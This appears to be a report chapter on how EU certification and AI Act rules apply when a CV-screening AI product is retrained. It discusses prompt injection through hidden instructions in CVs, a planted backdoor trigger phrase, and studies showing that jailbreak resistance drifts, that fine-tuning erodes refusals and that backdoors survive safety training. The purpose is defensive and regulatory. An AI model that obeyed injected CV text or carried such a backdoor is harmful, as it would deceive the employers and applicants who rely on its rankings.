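Under the scheme's rules, published on EUR-Lex, a vendor that changes a certified product and wants to keep the certificate must send the certification body an impact analysis report. The report describes each change, lists the affected documents and gives the vendor's view of how the change affects assurance. The certification body then decides whether the change is minor or major. In the December 2025 amendment, the European Commission defined a major change as one that "may adversely impact the assurance expressed in the EUCC certificate", and a minor change as one that does not. Several minor changes can together amount to a major one, and a bug fix can be major if its effects are hard to predict.

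| Situation | Procedure | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Minor change | The certificate stays in force, with a published maintenance report | Usually none |
| Major change | Re-evaluation, then a new certificate if the product passes | Whatever the change affects |
| Same product, new threats | Re-assessment, after which the certification body confirms, extends, re-scopes or withdraws the certificate | Vulnerability analysis and fresh evidence about the development environment |

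Buyers can easily misread a maintenance report. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017), guidance for smart card evaluations, warns that maintenance gives no assurance against attack methods discovered since the original certificate. A certificate from 2025 with maintenance reports up to 2028 still reflects only what the evaluators knew in 2025. Only a re-assessment or re-evaluation accounts for newer attacks, and the rules set no regular interval for either. National authorities must check at least 4% of certificates each year, which they choose according to risk. If they chose at random, a certificate would have about an 18% chance of being checked in five years.

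A vendor can also include its patching process in the original certification. It may then release patches that affect only functions outside the target of evaluation, that make a minor change agreed in advance, or that fix a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects. For a critical vulnerability, the vendor must send the patch to the laboratory within five working days but may install it on customers' systems before the laboratory has finished.

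The amendment also allows certification of a product series, a set of one applicant's products that share a functional basis and meet the same security needs but differ in design, hardware or software. The CV vendor might propose a series of models fine-tuned for hospitals, banks and schools. One evaluation of the login could cover all of them because they share the code, but resistance to prompt injection would have to be evaluated for each model because each was fine-tuned on different data. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* page lists separate guidelines on evaluating a series and on telling minor changes from major ones.

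### Which changes to an AI product fit these rules

The definitions classify a change by its effect on the claims in the certificate. The CV vendor's certificate covers the login, encryption and log but contains no claim about the scores, so replacing the entire model would not affect anything certified. The certification body could correctly call that a minor change, and the certificate would remain valid even if the new model shortlisted every CV containing a hidden instruction.

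If the vendor had added a claim about the ranking, almost any new training run would be a major change, because nobody can rule out a harmful effect without testing. The Joint Interpretation Library describes a close parallel in hardware. When a chip maker adds a function to one block and the design software lays out the whole chip again, the result is physically a new chip and needs full testing, even though its functions and interfaces may be the same. Similarly, a training run can alter parameters throughout a model even if the vendor changed only some of the examples.

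| Change | With the vendor's present certificate | With a claim about the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Minor, or outside the target of evaluation | Major |
| New system prompt (the vendor's fixed instructions) | Minor | Probably major |
| New data source for retrieval | Minor, unless it needs new access rights or connections | Major if outsiders can write to the source |
| Supplier's new version of the base model | Minor, or outside the target of evaluation | Major |
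| Employer edits the selection criteria | Not a change to the product | Not a change to the product |

It is easy to misclassify a change to the system prompt as minor. In smart card certification, changing a setting for a function that doesn't affect security is normally minor and needs no penetration test, and CEN and CENELEC count system prompts as configuration in prEN 18282. But the CV product's prompt may include the sentence that tells the model to ignore commands in CVs, so someone who shortens the prompt could weaken that defence without changing any code.

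The CV vendor at least decides when to adopt a new base model. A vendor that uses a model hosted by another company may not know that the supplier has replaced it, and if so can't describe the change in an impact analysis report.

These rules also create a bad incentive, because a vendor that makes no claim about its model can retrain it every month at little cost, while a vendor that makes one may have to pay for a re-evaluation each time. Eurosmart, a trade association for the digital security industry, raised a different objection to the draft amendment. It wanted the definition of a major change to include any significant effect on assurance, good or bad, but the Commission kept the wording about adverse effects. Eurosmart's point is a good one for retrained models, because a laboratory would need to test even a vendor's sincere report that new data made its model more resistant. The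 word "may" in the definition probably allows a certification body to require that test.

### Evidence that resistance changes while the code does not

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with and without a role-play text written to defeat the models' refusals. With that text, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 barely improved, from 100% to 96%, and without the text its rate rose from 2% to 8%. If a company's product called one of these models, the product's resistance to this attack would have changed even if the company had not changed its own code.

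Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests by fine-tuning it on only 10 harmful examples, for under $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the models' refusals, though by less. This second result is more relevant to the CV vendor, whose past applications contain nothing dangerous.

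Both studies used models that are now old and measured refusals instead of manipulated scores. The effect on the CV product could be larger or smaller, but the vendor has no grounds for assuming it is zero.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the vendor did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. Article 15 is one of the high-risk requirements, so a new model that is easier to manipulate could count as a substantial modification even if it ranks honest applicants just as well.

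A vendor can avoid this by planning changes in advance. The CV vendor's technical documentation could describe a yearly round of fine-tuning on the same kind of data, followed by the same tests with the same pass marks. Article 43(4) expressly exempts such predetermined changes for systems that continue to learn after sale. The CV model does not continue to learn after sale, so its vendor would have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition.

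A vendor's statement that it "may retrain the model at any time" should not be enough to make every later version a planned change, because Annex IV to the Act calls for a detailed description of predetermined changes and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant. Planning a change removes only the need for a new assessment, and the duty to keep the system secure throughout its life cycle still applies.

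In June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. Meanwhile, a cautious vendor could treat a retrained model as a planned change only if it passes every test the previous version passed.

An employer could also trigger these rules by fine-tuning the CV model on its own hiring decisions in a way the vendor had not planned. Under Article 25(1), a user or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's obligations, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

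### Handling and reporting vulnerabilities

EUCC certificate holders must record every potential vulnerability in the product and analyse its impact, using the attack-potential table where it applies. If a vulnerability is exploitable at the certificate's level and has no remedy, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, so a vendor that claimed complete protection against it could lose its certificate over a single easy attack. A vendor that claimed only a maximum success rate for attacks would just have to bring the rate back below that maximum. While a remedy is pending, the certification body may suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, or up to a year with the national authority's approval, and the vendor must inform buyers.

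Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act adds duties to report to the authorities. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Nemko (2025), a test laboratory, gives 11 September 2026 as the starting date for these duties, so they already apply. They also cover products put on sale before the Act's main requirements take effect.

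The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include weaknesses in a model. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the system owner's permission. An employer would have such evidence if it found instructions in white text in CVs and could show that they had moved applicants onto the shortlist. The vendor would then arguably have 24 hours to send a warning. One notification for the weakness should be enough, since reporting every doctored CV separately would serve no purpose.

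From December 2027, manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, supply security updates separately from new functions. The CV vendor can easily separate the two for the login page, but this is harder for a retrained model, because retraining it to resist an attack may also change how it scores honest applicants. CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), a draft standard on vulnerability handling under the Act, completed its public enquiry in March 2026. An EUCC certificate does not yet give a presumption of conformity with the Act. ENISA's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation via EUCC and its applicable technical elements* (2025) explains that this would need a separate legal act.

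### Why repairing a learned flaw differs from patching

Suppose the vendor discovers the "keen amateur beekeeper" backdoor in its model. The vendor could try several repairs, but none works like a patch to the login page.

The fastest fix is to filter the phrase out of CVs before the model reads them. The vendor could release this within a day, and a conventional tester could check the filter. But the backdoor remains in the model, and part of the phrase or a variation on it may still set it off. The filter would also remove the hobby from an honest applicant's CV, which matters little here but would be serious if the trigger were the name of a university.

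Retraining without the poisoned examples is the most reliable repair if the vendor knows which examples are poisoned and still has a copy of the model from before it was trained on them. The vendor can do this for its own fine-tuning data. If the backdoor came with the base model, the vendor would have to switch to another base model and repeat nearly all its tests.

The vendor could also try to train the behaviour away. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sleeper Agents* on models they had trained to have backdoors. In one experiment, they searched for prompts that produced the unwanted response without containing the trigger, then trained the model not to respond to them that way. The model still gave the unwanted response to the real trigger almost every time, so the training had made the backdoor harder to notice without removing it.

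Methods for making a model "unlearn" something have a similar weakness. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts and then retrained the models on some of them. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning on the other facts. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 10 unrelated examples and restored most of the hazardous abilities that one unlearning method had suppressed.

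Supposedly forgotten knowledge can return without an attacker. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's general usefulness. They report that the treated models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget on average, but 83% after a routine conversion to 4-bit parameters.

These unlearning studies are about removing knowledge, and a backdoor may fade more easily, as one did in Souly and colleagues' work. Still, passing a test right after the repair is weak evidence that the flaw is gone. The vendor should test the repaired model again after converting it and after a short trial of fine-tuning, using both the original trigger phrase and variations on it.

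### Choosing what to retest

European standards on AI security make retesting part of a product's life cycle. According to AI News, ETSI's EN 304 223 requires developers to treat a major update, such as retraining on new data, as a new version and repeat the security testing. The verification requirements in the draft prEN 18282 include a clause called "Life cycle triggers". The clause is about a page at most, so it probably leaves much of the choice of tests to the vendor.

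For the CV-screening product, the vendor and employer could agree on the following:

| Change | Tests to repeat | Tests that can usually wait |
|---|---|---|
| Program code, with the same model | Harmful model output; weight theft; doctored CVs if the file reader or a filter changed | Poisoning, backdoor scans |
| System prompt or filter | Doctored CVs, with ordinary and informed attackers | Backdoor scans, weight theft |
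| New data source for retrieval | Who can edit the source; planted documents; altered criteria | Extraction, weight theft |
| New fine-tuning on the same base model | Checks on the new data; backdoor scans; doctored CVs; leakage of training data; extraction | Provenance of the base model, harmful model output |
| New base model | Provenance and all tests of the model | Harmful model output, if the code is unchanged |
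| Conversion to fewer digits | Backdoor scans, doctored CVs and leakage, on the converted file | Checks on the data, weight theft |
| Repair of a backdoor | The trigger and its variations, before and after conversion; then the tests for new fine-tuning | Weight theft |
| No change, but a new attack is public | The new attack; the informed-attacker test | Everything the attack does not affect |

A vendor can save effort by running the old and new models on the same doctored CVs. Suppose 6 of 300 reach the shortlist with the old model and 15 with the new one. If 3 of the CVs succeed with both models, 3 succeed only with the old model and 12 only with the new one. Two equally resistant models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3.5% of the time, so the new model is probably weaker, though the earlier caution about repeated wordings still applies.

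The same comparison is less trustworthy when it favours the new model. The testers developed their best texts against the old model, and those texts may fail only because they don't suit the new one. Before accepting an improvement, the laboratory should give the testers time to write attacks against the new model.

These measures help only if the employer knows that something has changed. It can record checksums of the model file and system prompt when it accepts the product, compare them after each update, and require new test results from the vendor if either differs.
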